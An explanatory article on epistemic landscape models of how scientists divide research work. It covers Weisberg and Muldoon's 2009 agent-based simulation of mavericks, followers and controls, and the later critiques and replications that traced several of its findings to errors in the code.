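# Epistemic landscape models of mavericks, followers and research strategy

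## What is an epistemic landscape?

An epistemic landscape is a map of the possible ways to research one scientific topic ("epistemic" means "having to do with knowledge"). Each point is a research approach, and its height represents the importance of what scientists would learn from that approach. Philosophers of science place simulated scientists on these maps, give them simple rules for moving around, and watch how quickly the group finds the high ground. They do this to learn how a scientific community should divide its work.

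How scientists divide their work matters because choices that look sensible for each scientist can produce a poor result for the group. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010), illustrates this with a community that wants to work out the metabolic pathway behind a biological process. One approach has a high chance of success if a fair number of people work on it, while another needs only a handful of people but has a low chance of success even then.

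Suppose, as an invented example, that ten scientists can each work on one of two approaches to a problem. The better approach succeeds with probability 0.62 if all ten work on it and 0.60 if only eight do, because each extra person adds less than the one before. The other approach is a long shot that succeeds with probability 0.10 if two people work on it. If two of the ten switch from the better approach to the long shot, the chance that at least one approach works rises from 0.62 to 1 − (0.40 × 0.90) = 0.64, provided the two outcomes are independent. But if each scientist considers only which approach is most likely to reach the truth, all ten will choose the better one.

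In the early 1990s Philip Kitcher, and later Michael Strevens, treated this as a problem of dividing scientists among a fixed set of known projects with one goal. In their models, each scientist knows how many people work on each project and how much one more person would help, and picks the project with the best personal reward. Since most of the credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first, each member of a crowded project has a smaller chance of earning it, so some ambitious scientists choose the long shots that the community needs somebody to try. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), later simulations by Ryan Muldoon and Weisberg showed that this self-organised division stops being optimal once scientists have only limited information about what their colleagues are working on or about the projects' prospects.

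Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, also wanted to model a different kind of research, in which scientists discover what is worth doing as they go along. The race to find the structure of DNA ended once somebody found it, because finding it a second time is of little use. In research on synthetic DNA, each result changed what other groups could do next, and none closed the topic. One group of chemists made new building blocks that work like the natural bases of DNA. That led a second group to build the new bases into a strand, which they called xDNA, and a third group then used computers to study how stable such molecules are and how they behave electronically. Weisberg and Muldoon think most scientific progress looks like this.

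### Wright's fitness landscapes

The idea of an epistemic landscape comes from biology. In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright presented his theory of evolution at an international congress. *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci 2008) recounts that Wright drew a contour map because his mentor feared biologists would not follow the mathematics without pictures. On one reading of the map, each point is a combination of genes, its neighbours are the combinations that differ by a single gene, and the height of the ground is fitness, meaning how well organisms with that combination survive and reproduce.

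Wright believed that this map would be extremely hilly. Skipper and Dietrich (2012), in *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape*, attribute the hills to interactions between genes: a gene that helps in one combination is likely to do harm in another. Wright put the number of separate peaks at about 10^800. He wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but many higher peaks may lie across a valley. Natural selection favours only uphill steps, and crossing a valley means going down first. Wright concluded that a species needs some large-scale process of trial and error. He proposed that this could happen if a species broke up into many small, partly separate populations, so that chance could carry one of them off its peak and onto the slope of another.

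Biologists still disagree about how often evolution works that way. They also disagree about whether a flat drawing of a space with thousands of dimensions misleads more than it helps, and the same worry applies to maps of research. But the problem of getting stuck on a modest peak also arises in science, and it is the main idea philosophers took from Wright.

### Topic, approach and significance

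An epistemic landscape covers one topic. For Weisberg and Muldoon, a topic is about as broad as the subject of a specialised conference or an advanced monograph, such as how young children engage in pretend play or how plants communicate using chemicals.

An approach is one specific way of investigating the topic. It consists of a research question, the instruments and techniques for gathering data, the methods for analysing the data, and the background theories used to interpret them. Changing any of these gives a different approach. In research on treating HIV, one of Weisberg and Muldoon's examples, approaches can differ in the drug tested, the treatment cycle and the protocol for assessing patients. One point on the landscape might be a trial of a particular drug on a weekly cycle with a particular blood test. A trial of the same drug on a fortnightly cycle would be close to it, while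 a trial of an unrelated drug with a different test would be far away.

The height of a point is its significance, meaning the value of the truth that the approach yields. A result can be true and still interest almost nobody, as with most null results. Weisberg and Muldoon take no position on whether significance comes from nature, the goals of science or social forces. They assume only that scientists working on the same topic would judge it in nearly the same way, which they admit is an idealisation. In the HIV example, the whole community would have to broadly agree on which trial results matter most.

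Approaches can vary in many respects, so a realistic map would have many dimensions. To make the simulation manageable, Weisberg and Muldoon use two dimensions for the approach and a third, height, for its significance. They divide the ground into a grid of 101 by 101 patches, which gives 10,201 approaches. The grid wraps at its edges to form a torus, or doughnut shape, so a scientist who walks off the right-hand side reappears on the left, and one who walks off the top reappears at the bottom. This gives every patch the same number of neighbours.

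Two smooth hills rise from this grid, and everywhere else the significance is zero. The height of a hill centred on the patch (x₀, y₀) follows a bell-shaped function:

height = A × exp(−[a(x − x₀)² + b(x − x₀)(y − y₀) + c(y − y₀)²])

Here A is the height of the summit, while a, b and c control how steeply the ground falls away in each direction. One hill has a summit of 0.75, and the other is broader and slightly lower, at 0.70. Only the order of the heights affects what the simulated scientists do, so the exact values don't matter. Weisberg and Muldoon invented this terrain rather than copying it from a real field. They chose its shape because they expect most topics to have more than one cluster of promising approaches, with good approaches lying near other good ones. This closeness is important in the model because it means that a scientist's current position gives useful hints about the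 patches next to it.

### How simulated scientists search

Weisberg and Muldoon study the search with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals each follow simple rules and the modeller observes what the group does. The method suits communities whose members differ from one another, because they are often too complicated to model with equations alone. Each simulated scientist has a position on the map, some memory of where it has been, and a rule for choosing its next step. It starts at a random spot on the flat ground and cannot see the whole terrain. In each round, or cycle, every scientist applies its rule once. The results depend heavily on the random starting positions, so modellers run each set-up many times and report averages.

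The simplest sensible rule is hill climbing, in which an agent takes a step, keeps it if the ground is higher, and otherwise goes back and tries another direction. A hill climber on a slope will eventually reach a peak, but it may not be the global peak, which is the highest point on the map. It may be only a local peak, which is higher than everything right next to it. Every small step from a local peak leads downwards, so a hill climber stays there even if there is higher ground elsewhere. An HIV team on a local peak would find that every small change to its trial made the results less valuable, and it would have no way of knowing that work on a quite different drug would be worth more. Hill climbing also gives no guidance on flat ground, so a workable rule must let the agent wander until it reaches a slope.

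Scientists in this model can also learn from each other by looking at the eight patches that surround their own, called the Moore neighbourhood. Nearby patches represent similar work, and scientists on adjacent patches may live far apart and never have met. Visitors leave a marker on each patch, roughly equivalent to a publication, so that others can tell which neighbouring approaches somebody has tried and how significant the results were. Weisberg and Muldoon compare three kinds of scientist: controls, who ignore the markers; followers, who prefer patches that others have visited; and mavericks, who prefer patches that nobody has visited.

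This contrast resembles the one between exploration and exploitation in the study of organisations and learning. Exploitation is using what one already knows, and exploration is looking for something new. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a scientist wants to improve on a disease's existing treatment, which works poorly. She can keep working within the dominant theory of what causes the disease, or she can pursue novel ideas in the hope of a breakthrough. If she spends too much time on the dominant theory, she may never find the best treatment, but if she spends too much on novel ideas, she never gets full use out of what she has found.

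The 2009 model, however, contains only exploration. Visiting a patch uses no resources, takes one step wherever the patch is, and always reveals the full truth the approach can yield. Weisberg and Muldoon left exploitation out because it would require research to use resources and a gap between finding a promising approach and getting a publishable result from it. Followers and mavericks are therefore both explorers in the strict sense and differ only in where they look.

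### Two yardsticks

One measure of how well a community has searched is the time it needs to visit both peaks, called "epistemic success" in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015). A peak counts as found as soon as one scientist reaches it. Some communities never find both, so modellers also report the share of simulation runs in which the community succeeds before a time limit.

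Epistemic progress is Weisberg and Muldoon's measure of how thoroughly the community has covered the valuable ground:

epistemic progress = (visited patches with significance above zero) ÷ (all patches with significance above zero)

They added this measure because much important research happens on the slopes, where approaches are valuable but not the best available. The measure gives equal weight to every visited patch on a hill, from the lowest slope to the summit.

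The two measures can easily give different results. If one scientist walks straight up each hill, the community has quick epistemic success but almost no epistemic progress. If fifty scientists comb every patch of one hill and nobody finds the other, the community has made a good deal of progress but reached only one of the two peaks. Whether one research strategy is better than another therefore depends on the measure, and usually on the length of the simulation as well, since a slow strategy may eventually overtake a fast one.

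### Coordination and diversity

The phrase "division of cognitive labour" is ambiguous, which became central to the argument over Weisberg and Muldoon's results. Alexander and colleagues separate two meanings. Epistemic coordination means that different scientists work on different approaches, so they occupy different patches on the map. Cognitive diversity means that different scientists use different rules to choose their approaches. For example, one picks a method because it is fashionable, another because it is unusual.

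A community can have coordination or diversity without the other. If a hundred scientists all follow the rule "go where nobody has been", they will spread out across the map, so they are coordinated even though they think alike. A follower and a maverick who arrive at the same patch for opposite reasons are diverse, but while they are there they duplicate each other's work. Kitcher and Strevens explained only coordination. Their scientists end up on different projects, but they all choose them by the same kind of calculation.

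Hardly anybody doubts that coordination is useful, since it saves a community from duplicating work. Weisberg and Muldoon argued that diversity helps too, because a few mavericks spur a larger number of followers to explore more. This is much harder to establish. If a modeller adds mavericks to a group of followers and the group improves, the improvement may come from the mavericks' own work. Alexander and colleagues point out that even if the mavericks do make the followers better, the case for a mixed group depends on each follower achieving more than another maverick would have in the same place. Otherwise the community would do best with mavericks alone.

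## What did Weisberg and Muldoon find about mavericks and followers?

Weisberg and Muldoon found that all-maverick communities searched the landscape far better than communities of controls, and that communities of followers did worst. They nevertheless concluded that science does best with many followers and a few mavericks. Their simulations directly show the advantage of mavericks. The case for a mixture also depends on an inference about why followers seem to improve when mavericks join them, and on the assumption that mavericks cost more, a difference the simulations don't include.

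### The two hills

On the wrapped grid of 101 by 101 patches, the taller hill has its summit at (25, 25) and the broader one at (−5, −5). The origin lies inside the grid, so coordinates can be negative. With the published values in the bell-shaped function, the heights are:

taller hill = 0.75 × exp(−[0.02(x − 25)² + 0.01(x − 25)(y − 25) + 0.02(y − 25)²])

broader hill = 0.70 × exp(−[0.01(x + 5)² + 0.01(x + 5)(y + 5) + 0.01(y + 5)²])

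The patch at (30, 25) is five steps to one side of the taller summit. Since x − 25 is 5 and y − 25 is 0, only the first term in the square brackets is left, and the height is 0.75 × exp(−0.02 × 25) = 0.75 × exp(−0.5), or about 0.45. The same calculation five steps to the side of the broader summit gives 0.70 × exp(−0.25), or about 0.55, because the broader hill falls away more slowly, though its summit is lower.

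Each hill in the model is a bell-shaped curve, which never quite reaches zero, so significance jumps from zero to a positive value at the hill's edge. The size of the jump doesn't affect how the scientists behave. Based on counts in Alexander and colleagues, the two hills together cover roughly a fifth of the grid.

All the scientists start on the flat ground outside the hills, so they have to find a hill and then climb it. A strategy can fail at either step.

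### The three rules

A control remembers only the significance of its current patch and of the one before. It does not notice other scientists, even on the same patch. In each cycle it steps forward in the direction it is facing. If the new patch is more significant than the last, it steps forward again. If the new patch is less significant, it goes back and turns to face a random direction. If the two patches are equal, as they are on flat ground, it has a 2% chance of taking a step in a random new direction, and otherwise it waits for the next cycle. Since every cycle begins with a step forward, a control following these rules as written crosses flat ground in long straight lines and turns about once every 50 cycles. Alexander and colleagues point out that the rules can be read in other ways. They also found that the computer program departed from the published rules for controls and followers,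 which affected the results for both.

A follower begins each cycle by checking whether anyone has visited any of the eight patches around it. If any visited patch is more significant than its own, it moves to the best one, breaking ties at random. If the visited patches are no better than its own, it moves to an unvisited patch, or stops if there are none left. If nobody has visited any of the eight, it picks one at random.

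If a maverick's current patch is lower than its previous one, it steps back and turns to face a random direction. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring patch that nobody has visited, choosing at random if there are several. If there are none, it moves to a neighbouring patch that is higher than its own, or stops if there isn't one.

In an invented example, a scientist has just moved from a patch worth 0.25 to one worth 0.30. Of the eight neighbouring patches, colleagues have visited three, worth 0.28, 0.33 and 0.36. The scientist has just left a fourth, and nobody has tried the other four. A control ignores colleagues' visits and keeps going in the direction it is facing. A follower moves to the patch worth 0.36. A maverick picks one of the four untried patches, which might be worth 0.40 or 0.20. If it is worth 0.20, the maverick steps back in the next cycle and tries again. In HIV research,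 a follower would adopt the best treatment protocol that a similar team had published, while a maverick would try an untested variation.

The maverick rule makes a maverick avoid patches it has already visited itself, as well as those its colleagues have visited. Even a lone maverick would therefore search flat ground efficiently.

### How each strategy performed alone

Weisberg and Muldoon first tested communities in which everyone followed the same rule. They put ten controls on the landscape and ran the simulation until the controls had found both peaks or 50,000 cycles had passed. The controls succeeded in 95 of 100 runs. The mean time in those 95 runs was 6,075 cycles, but the median was 2,553, because a few very slow runs pulled the average up. The fastest run took 553 cycles and the slowest 43,004. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that in the other five runs, all ten controls had probably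 ended up on the same peak.

Weisberg and Muldoon suggest imagining each cycle as an average day of research. The limit of 50,000 cycles would then be almost 137 years, and a search by ten controls would take nearly 17 years on average. Increasing the number of controls from ten to twenty halved the median search time, and twenty controls found both peaks in every run. Beyond about thirty, adding ten more made little difference.

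Followers did much worse. Ten followers found both peaks in none of 100 runs, and at least one peak in only 3%. With 200 followers, they found at least one peak in 60% of runs and both in 12%. The successful runs were very fast, averaging 56 cycles, which suggests that success depended on where the followers happened to start. Weisberg and Muldoon also traced the paths of 300 followers. Those who began close to a hill followed one another up it, though some got in each other's way and circled on the slope without reaching the top. The great majority began further away and never reached a hill. A lone follower ended up following its own trail, and groups circled around the trails they had made.

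Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking 80 cycles on average. At one cycle per day, that is less than three months, compared with nearly 17 years for the controls. A hundred mavericks took 37 cycles and two hundred took 33, so a small group already achieved most of the possible time savings.

The results for epistemic progress, the share of valuable patches that the community has visited, put the strategies in the same order:

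| Community | Cycles | Epistemic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 followers | 1,000 | 0.0065 |
| 400 followers | 1,000 | 0.17 |
| 400 controls | 500 | 0.24 |
| 400 controls | 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 10 mavericks | 200 | 0.10 |
| 100 mavericks | 200 | 0.55 |
| 400 mavericks | 200 | 0.90 |

Four hundred followers visited 17% of the valuable patches in 1,000 cycles, while 400 mavericks visited 90% in 200 cycles. If the hills cover about a fifth of the grid, the followers visited fewer than one valuable patch per follower. More time would not have helped them, because communities of followers soon stopped making new discoveries.

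Ten mavericks made little progress despite their success at finding peaks, because they climb so efficiently that they reach the summits before they have explored much of the slopes. After another 300 cycles, their progress had risen only from 0.10 to 0.12. A community needs very few mavericks to find the best approaches quickly, but many to map all the worthwhile ones.

Weisberg and Muldoon see a link between mavericks and the scientists in Kitcher's and Strevens's models, who avoid crowded projects. Mavericks also avoid ground that others have covered, but without knowing how promising the alternatives are.

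Followers' poor performance is more surprising, because imitation does well in many models from game theory, as the philosopher Mayo-Wilson (2014) remarks in *ABMs in Philosophy of Science*, lecture slides on agent-based models. Mavericks also use information about what others have done, so learning from colleagues was evidently not the problem in itself. Weisberg and Muldoon conclude that using this information in the wrong way can be disastrous.

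*Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2018) independently replicated the simulation in a different programming language, using the follower rule from the original program. Mavericks again did best, followed by controls and then followers. The 400 mavericks visited almost 80% of the valuable patches in 200 cycles, somewhat below the original 90%. The original results are therefore unlikely to have come from a fault in the programming language or its random number generator. Because the replication copied the program's follower rule, it does not show that the program matched the rules in the original paper.

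### What happened when mavericks joined followers

Weisberg and Muldoon then mixed the two types, first adding a single maverick to 400 followers and running the simulation for 1,000 cycles. Epistemic progress rose by 0.02 on average, and the community visited 232 more patches, including those with no epistemic significance. Both differences were statistically significant, whereas adding one more follower made no statistically significant difference.

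This is a large effect for one scientist among 401, but it doesn't show that the followers changed their behaviour. A maverick prefers unvisited patches and can take up to 1,000 steps in 1,000 cycles, so it could have visited all 232 extra patches itself.

The next experiment added mavericks in groups of ten and measured progress after 500 cycles:

| Followers | Progress without mavericks | Progress with ten mavericks | Difference |
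|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The paper mistakenly describes these changes as increases of 214% and 165%. Those percentages are the new values as a share of the old ones. The rise from 0.07 to 0.15 is an increase of about 114%, and the rise from 0.17 to 0.28 is an increase of about 65%. These are still substantial gains from ten extra scientists.

### Do mavericks make followers more productive?

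Weisberg and Muldoon argue that mavericks improve a community both by making discoveries of their own and by stimulating the followers around them. The second effect could result from the model's rules. A maverick that climbs a slope leaves a trail of visited patches. A follower next to the trail moves onto a visited patch that is higher than its own, then onto the next one, and so climbs a hill it might never have found alone. The trail can also give a follower that is circling on flat ground somewhere new to go.

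Their evidence for this is in the last column of the table. Ten mavericks added 0.08 to the community of 100 followers and 0.11 to the community of 400. If the mavericks were responsible for all the improvement, they should have added about the same amount to both communities, or slightly less to the larger one, because its followers would already have visited more of the patches that the mavericks discovered. Weisberg and Muldoon infer that the mavericks were also helping the followers, and that the larger community had more followers to help.

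The paper's figures weaken this inference. Ten mavericks with no followers made progress of 0.12 in 500 cycles, which is more than they added to either mixed community, so their own work could account for the whole improvement in both. The only remaining support for the inference is the small difference between 0.11 and 0.08 in two sets of simulations.

A second argument comes from runs with 400 scientists. Weisberg and Muldoon varied the share of mavericks and counted every patch the community visited, valuable or not. As the share of mavericks rose from 2% to 10%, the number of patches visited grew to three and then four times the number followers visited alone. With 40% mavericks, the community visited around 90% of the landscape in 500 cycles. Because mavericks soon settle on the peaks, Weisberg and Muldoon reasoned that followers stimulated by passing mavericks must have done most of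 the extra exploration.

But Weisberg and Muldoon did not report how many patches each type visited, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the mavericks' own visits. Four hundred followers with no mavericks visited only slightly more than 1,000 patches, so tripling the total takes about 2,000 more. Eight mavericks, or 2% of the community, could visit up to 4,000 patches in 500 cycles if they never settled, though they would probably visit fewer.

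Alexander and colleagues counted the patches visited by followers and mavericks separately. They corrected the follower rule, added between 10 and 50 mavericks to communities of 100 to 400 followers, and ran each combination 100 times for 1,000 cycles. The followers did no better with mavericks than without them. A hundred followers alone visited 23% of the valuable patches, and when 50 mavericks joined them, the followers' share fell to 21%. All the improvement in the community came from patches the mavericks visited.

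If anything, the followers held the mavericks back. Fifty mavericks visited 19% of the valuable patches when working alongside 100 followers, but only 12% alongside 400.

This test shows that mavericks do not stimulate followers who obey the published rule. It does not settle whether they helped the followers in the original program, many of whom had become stuck near their starting points. Alexander and colleagues reply that rescuing scientists who should never have been stuck is no argument for diversity. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto are more sympathetic to the original claim and think mavericks do seem to help followers reach better parts of the landscape. However, they report only community-wide totals for mixed communities, so their results cannot separate the followers' discoveries from the mavericks'.

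### Why have any followers?

Even if mavericks stimulate followers, a community of mavericks alone makes more progress than a mixed one. Ten mavericks and 400 followers reached progress of 0.28 in 500 cycles, while 100 mavericks alone, about a quarter as many people, reached 0.55 in 200 cycles.

In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, Thoma (2014) concludes that the 2009 results favour a community of only mavericks, which beats every mixed community on Weisberg and Muldoon's own measures. Mayo-Wilson similarly argues that replacing a single follower with a maverick always improves both the community's chance of finding the peaks and its progress. He adds that the simulations support diversity in another sense, because mavericks succeed by spreading out over many approaches. In Alexander and colleagues' terms, the results support epistemic coordination but not cognitive diversity.

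Weisberg and Muldoon give two reasons for keeping followers. One is that followers are good at what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called puzzle solving, the routine work of filling in the details of an accepted theory. Weisberg and Muldoon expect followers to explore the whole landscape and find every valuable patch. They think mavericks are less suited to long, patient work, such as measuring a known constant to one more decimal place.

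The simulations give little support to this division of roles. Followers on their own left about nine-tenths of the landscape unexplored, and mavericks covered far more. Real followers may well be better suited to patient work on a single approach, but the model leaves out such work because one visit reveals everything an approach can yield.

The other reason is cost. Weisberg and Muldoon say they can draw conclusions about the best mix only if they also assume that being a maverick costs more than being a follower. A follower can borrow techniques, equipment and background research from colleagues who have done similar work. A maverick avoids what others have done, so it has to develop more of these itself, which is expensive and may also harm its career. If mavericks are expensive enough, a community with a limited budget should hire only a few and fill the remaining places with followers.

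The assumption is plausible, but the model doesn't include costs. Thoma objects that followers achieve so little in these simulations that including them might not be worthwhile even if they were much cheaper. Each of the 400 followers discovered only about three new patches in 500 cycles.

By a rough calculation, a community of 400 followers and ten mavericks costs less than an equally productive group of mavericks only if one maverick costs more than about twelve followers. In the published results, the mixed community makes progress of 0.28, while ten mavericks alone make 0.12 and a hundred make at least 0.55. A straight line between the two maverick-only figures suggests that about 43 mavericks would reach 0.28, so the 400 followers contribute about as much as 33 extra mavericks would. The true threshold is probably higher than twelve, because each additional maverick contributes less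 than the one before, so fewer than 43 would be enough. With the corrected follower rule, the threshold would be lower, since those followers get more done.

Weisberg and Muldoon do not propose a best ratio of mavericks to followers, and they say that finding one would take a much more detailed model. They also warn that "it would be premature to draw quantitative conclusions from the models" until later work has relaxed the simplifying assumptions. This warning applies to both the threshold of twelve followers per maverick and any recommended share of mavericks in a real field.

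## Were the findings produced by errors in the code?

Errors in the code produced many of the findings. Weisberg and Muldoon's program departed from their published rules in two places, and both errors worsened the performance of the strategies that mavericks were compared with. When Alexander and colleagues corrected them, the controls, who ignore everyone else's work, covered far more of the valuable parts of the landscape than the mavericks did. The claim that mavericks stimulate followers failed for a different reason, which was that Weisberg and Muldoon had not counted the two groups' discoveries separately.

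### A suspiciously slow search

The first clue was that ten controls needed an average of 6,075 cycles to find both peaks, which seems a lot for agents that climb hills. To estimate a reasonable search time, Alexander and colleagues simulated two simpler kinds of searcher on the same landscape.

Under one search rule, an agent picks a direction at random and walks in a straight line forever, ignoring significance. The grid wraps at its edges, so an agent heading due east returns to its starting patch after 101 steps and then repeats the same row. But almost all directions have an irrational slope, so the agent's path never closes into a loop and eventually passes through every patch. Alexander and colleagues don't suggest that real scientists search this way. They use the rule as a baseline that an agent with more information should beat.

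The other searcher is a random walker. On flat ground it steps to any of the eight neighbouring patches with equal probability, and on a hill it follows the slope upwards. Alexander and colleagues could calculate exactly how long a single random walker takes to reach a hill. Let k be the expected number of steps from a given patch. If the patch is on a hill, k is 0. If it is on flat ground, the walker takes one step and then has the expected time of whichever neighbour it lands on:

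k = 1 + (k₁ + k₂ + … + k₈) ÷ 8

Here k₁ to k₈ are the expected times from the eight neighbours. Writing this equation for the flat patches and the edges of the hills produces a system of 8,273 equations. Solving the system gives an average of 882 steps for a walker that starts somewhere on the flat ground, and just over 1,600 steps from the worst starting patch.

The equations become unmanageable for a group of ten, so Alexander and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of each type of walker instead. The table shows their results beside the 2009 figures for controls.

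| Ten agents | Runs that found both peaks | Mean time | Median time | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls (2009) | 95% | 6,075 | 2,553 | 553 | 43,004 |
| Straight-line walkers | 99.8% | 1,855 | 1,430 | 43 | 32,167 |
| Random walkers | 98.9% | 249 | 141 | 14 | 4,241 |

On average, the controls took more than three times as long as walkers that went in a straight line regardless of the hills, and 24 times as long as random walkers. A few very slow runs raised the controls' mean. Comparing medians, they took less than twice as long as the straight-line walkers, but the random walkers were still much faster.

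Alexander and colleagues admit that the random walkers had an advantage on the hills. A random walker could tell which direction was uphill, while a control had to try a step and go back if the ground fell. They do not think this could explain a factor of 24. Each hill is only a few dozen patches across, so even inefficient climbing should take up little of a search that lasts thousands of cycles.

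### Controls that stood still

Weisberg and Muldoon had made their program available, so Alexander and colleagues could check what the controls were doing. Under the published rule, a control begins every cycle with a step forward, but the program left this step out. On flat ground, where all patches are worth the same, a control had a 2% chance of stepping in a random direction and otherwise stayed where it was.

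On flat ground, a control therefore moved about once every 50 cycles, each time in a new direction, when it should have travelled in long straight lines. Alexander and colleagues compare these agents to "lethargic random walkers". If a cycle is a day of research, as Weisberg and Muldoon suggest, a control on flat ground would stay with the same approach for about seven weeks before trying a neighbouring one.

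Mavericks had no such delay. In 200 cycles a maverick could make up to 200 moves, whereas a control on flat ground made about four. The 2009 comparison between them mostly measured this difference in speed, so it provides little evidence about whether avoiding other people's work helps.

The delay is more than enough to account for the controls' slow search. Slowing the random walkers down fiftyfold would raise their average from 249 steps to about 12,000 cycles, roughly double the controls' figure. In some of the five runs where the controls failed to find both peaks, the delay may also have made them run out of time. The limit of 50,000 cycles allowed a control only about 1,000 moves on flat ground, and the slowest successful group of random walkers needed 4,241. Weisberg and Muldoon assumed instead that all ten controls had settled on the same peak in those runs.

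Alexander and colleagues then simulated controls without the delay. They also removed a quirk in the published wording that would have let controls take two steps per cycle when going uphill. With these changes, ten controls found both peaks in every run, in 107 steps on average.

### Followers that followed themselves

The error in the code for followers was a single wrong symbol. Under the published rule, a follower moves to a visited neighbouring patch only if that patch is more significant than its own. The program instead tested whether the patch's significance was greater than *or equal to* that of the follower's own patch.

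This matters on flat ground, where every patch is equal. Suppose a follower starts on patch A, far from any hill and at least three patches from any other follower. The table shows its first four moves under each version.

| Move | Original program ("greater than or equal") | Corrected program ("greater than") |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No neighbour has a marker, so it steps at random to B | No neighbour has a marker, so it steps at random to B |
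| 2 | A has a marker and is equal to B, so it steps back to A | A is not higher than B, so it steps to an unvisited patch, C |
| 3 | B has a marker and is equal to A, so it steps to B | No visited neighbour is higher than C, so it steps to an unvisited patch, D |
| 4 | It steps back to A | It steps to an unvisited patch, E |

The original follower spends the rest of the simulation moving back and forth between A and B, because its own visit to A left a marker there and the program treats that marker like another agent's. The corrected follower keeps moving to new patches. It can still get stuck, though no longer on its second move, if it reaches a patch where it has already visited all the neighbouring patches and none of them is higher. Under the published rule it then stops, while in Alexander and colleagues' version it moves back and forth between two patches.

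On a slope, two neighbouring patches rarely have exactly the same height, so the error makes little difference there. A follower that happened to start beside a hill could step onto it by chance and then climb normally. This explains why the 2009 followers rarely found both peaks but were very quick when they did.

Lone followers ended up on their own trails mostly because of a weakness in the program. Weisberg and Muldoon noticed this behavior but attributed it to following as a strategy. In their plot of 300 followers, most of the tracks are only two patches long.

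Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that a scientist might reasonably switch to an approach that is only as good as their own, either to join forces with colleagues or because it suits the lab's expertise. They tested two fixes. One changed "greater than or equal" to "greater than", and made the followers about ten times as efficient as the originals. The other kept "greater than or equal" but barred followers from returning to patches they had visited themselves, and made them about fifteen times as efficient. The original followers seem to have done badly because the code didn't distinguish their own trails from those of others. Accepting equally good approaches did no harm and may even have helped.

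Alexander and colleagues' figures imply a smaller improvement. In the 2009 paper, a hundred followers covered 7% of the valuable patches in 500 cycles. After the correction, they covered 23%, about three times as much.

### The ranking after the corrections

Alexander and colleagues found no error in the maverick rule. They reran all three strategies with the repaired rules for controls and followers, 100 times for each size of community. For 100 agents, the results were as follows:

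| 100 agents | Valuable patches visited after 200 steps | After 500 steps | Mean time to find both peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 67% | 74% | 42 |
| Mavericks | 37% | 37% | 54 |
| Followers | 23% | 23% | 52 |

The controls went from far behind the mavericks to well ahead of them. They also led in smaller and larger communities. In 200 steps, ten controls visited 19% of the valuable patches, compared with 8% for ten mavericks, and 200 controls visited 84%, compared with 51% for 200 mavericks.

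The corrected followers still explored the least of the landscape, but they no longer did badly at finding peaks. With 100 agents, every run of every strategy found both peaks. Ten followers found both in 79% of runs and ten mavericks in 75%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With 200 agents, the followers were slightly faster than the mavericks, taking 43 steps rather than 49.

The mavericks' own scores are puzzling. Nobody had reported a fault in their rule, yet they did clearly worse than in the original paper:

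| Mavericks | Measure | 2009 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Runs that found both peaks | 99% | 75% |
| 10 | Mean time to find both | 80 | 121 |
| 100 | Mean time to find both | 37 | 54 |
| 100 | Valuable patches visited after 200 steps | 55% | 37% |
| 200 | Valuable patches visited after 200 steps | 75% | 51% |

The starting positions may have differed between the two studies. Weisberg and Muldoon scattered their scientists at random over the flat ground. A footnote in the 2015 paper describes agents that start in groups, with each group facing the same way. That footnote accompanies the runs for an additional strategy, the swarm, in which agents steer by the movements of those around them. The paper doesn't make clear whether the mavericks, followers and controls also started in groups. It also doesn't explain why the mavericks scored lower, and the cause remains unknown.

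The corrected controls' lead in coverage seems secure, at least on these two hills, but their lead in finding the peaks depends on which set of maverick results one uses. Even if the mavericks' original scores are right, the corrected controls cover more of the valuable ground, with 67% against 55% for 100 agents and 84% against 75% for 200. But on the original figures, 100 mavericks found both peaks in 37 cycles, slightly faster than the corrected controls' 42, and with 200 agents the two strategies tied at 33.

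### Counting mavericks and followers separately

With a working follower rule, Alexander and colleagues could also test fairly whether mavericks stimulate followers. They counted the two groups' visits separately and found that the whole gain in coverage came from the mavericks' own visits. With 50 mavericks present, 100 followers covered 21% of the valuable patches, slightly less than the 23% they covered without mavericks, and the mavericks covered 19%.

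By these figures, the mixed community of 100 followers and 50 mavericks covered at most 40% of the valuable ground in 1,000 steps, and it reached 40% only if the two groups never visited the same patch. In the corrected comparison, 100 controls covered 74% in 500 steps.

The mistaken claim about stimulation was not caused by a programming error. Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020), in *Argumentative Landscapes*, attribute it to an insufficiently detailed analysis of the program's output. Correct code would not have prevented it, because a community's total doesn't show who did the work. But the coding error did make the claim more tempting, because when most followers are stuck on two patches, it is natural to suppose that a passing maverick could free them.

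### In what sense the program was "correct"

Three years after this critique, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto examined the model again and judged its computing mechanism correct. They asked the narrow question of whether a fault in NetLogo had distorted the results. Weisberg and Muldoon wrote their simulation in NetLogo, a system for agent-based models that provides many ready-made functions, and a fault in one of those functions could affect the results without the modeller noticing. Muldoon himself had suggested in 2007 that modellers reproduce a simulation in other programming languages to see whether the results hold.

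Their replication used FreePascal, which gives the programmer more control over details, and kept the "greater than or equal" test in the follower rule. They use "correct" to mean that another language reproduces the results, so the results are not an artifact of NetLogo.

This doesn't conflict with the 2015 diagnosis. If somebody types 21 instead of 12 into two calculators, both will give the same wrong total, and the match shows only that the calculators work. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto say that the program's follower rule differs from the published one, and they credit Alexander and colleagues with finding the same discrepancy. Aydinonat and colleagues distinguish between the conceptual model, the set of rules described in a paper, and the computational model, the program that is supposed to carry them out. Weisberg and Muldoon's program supports some conclusions about the agents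 it simulated, but those agents differ from the ones described in their paper.

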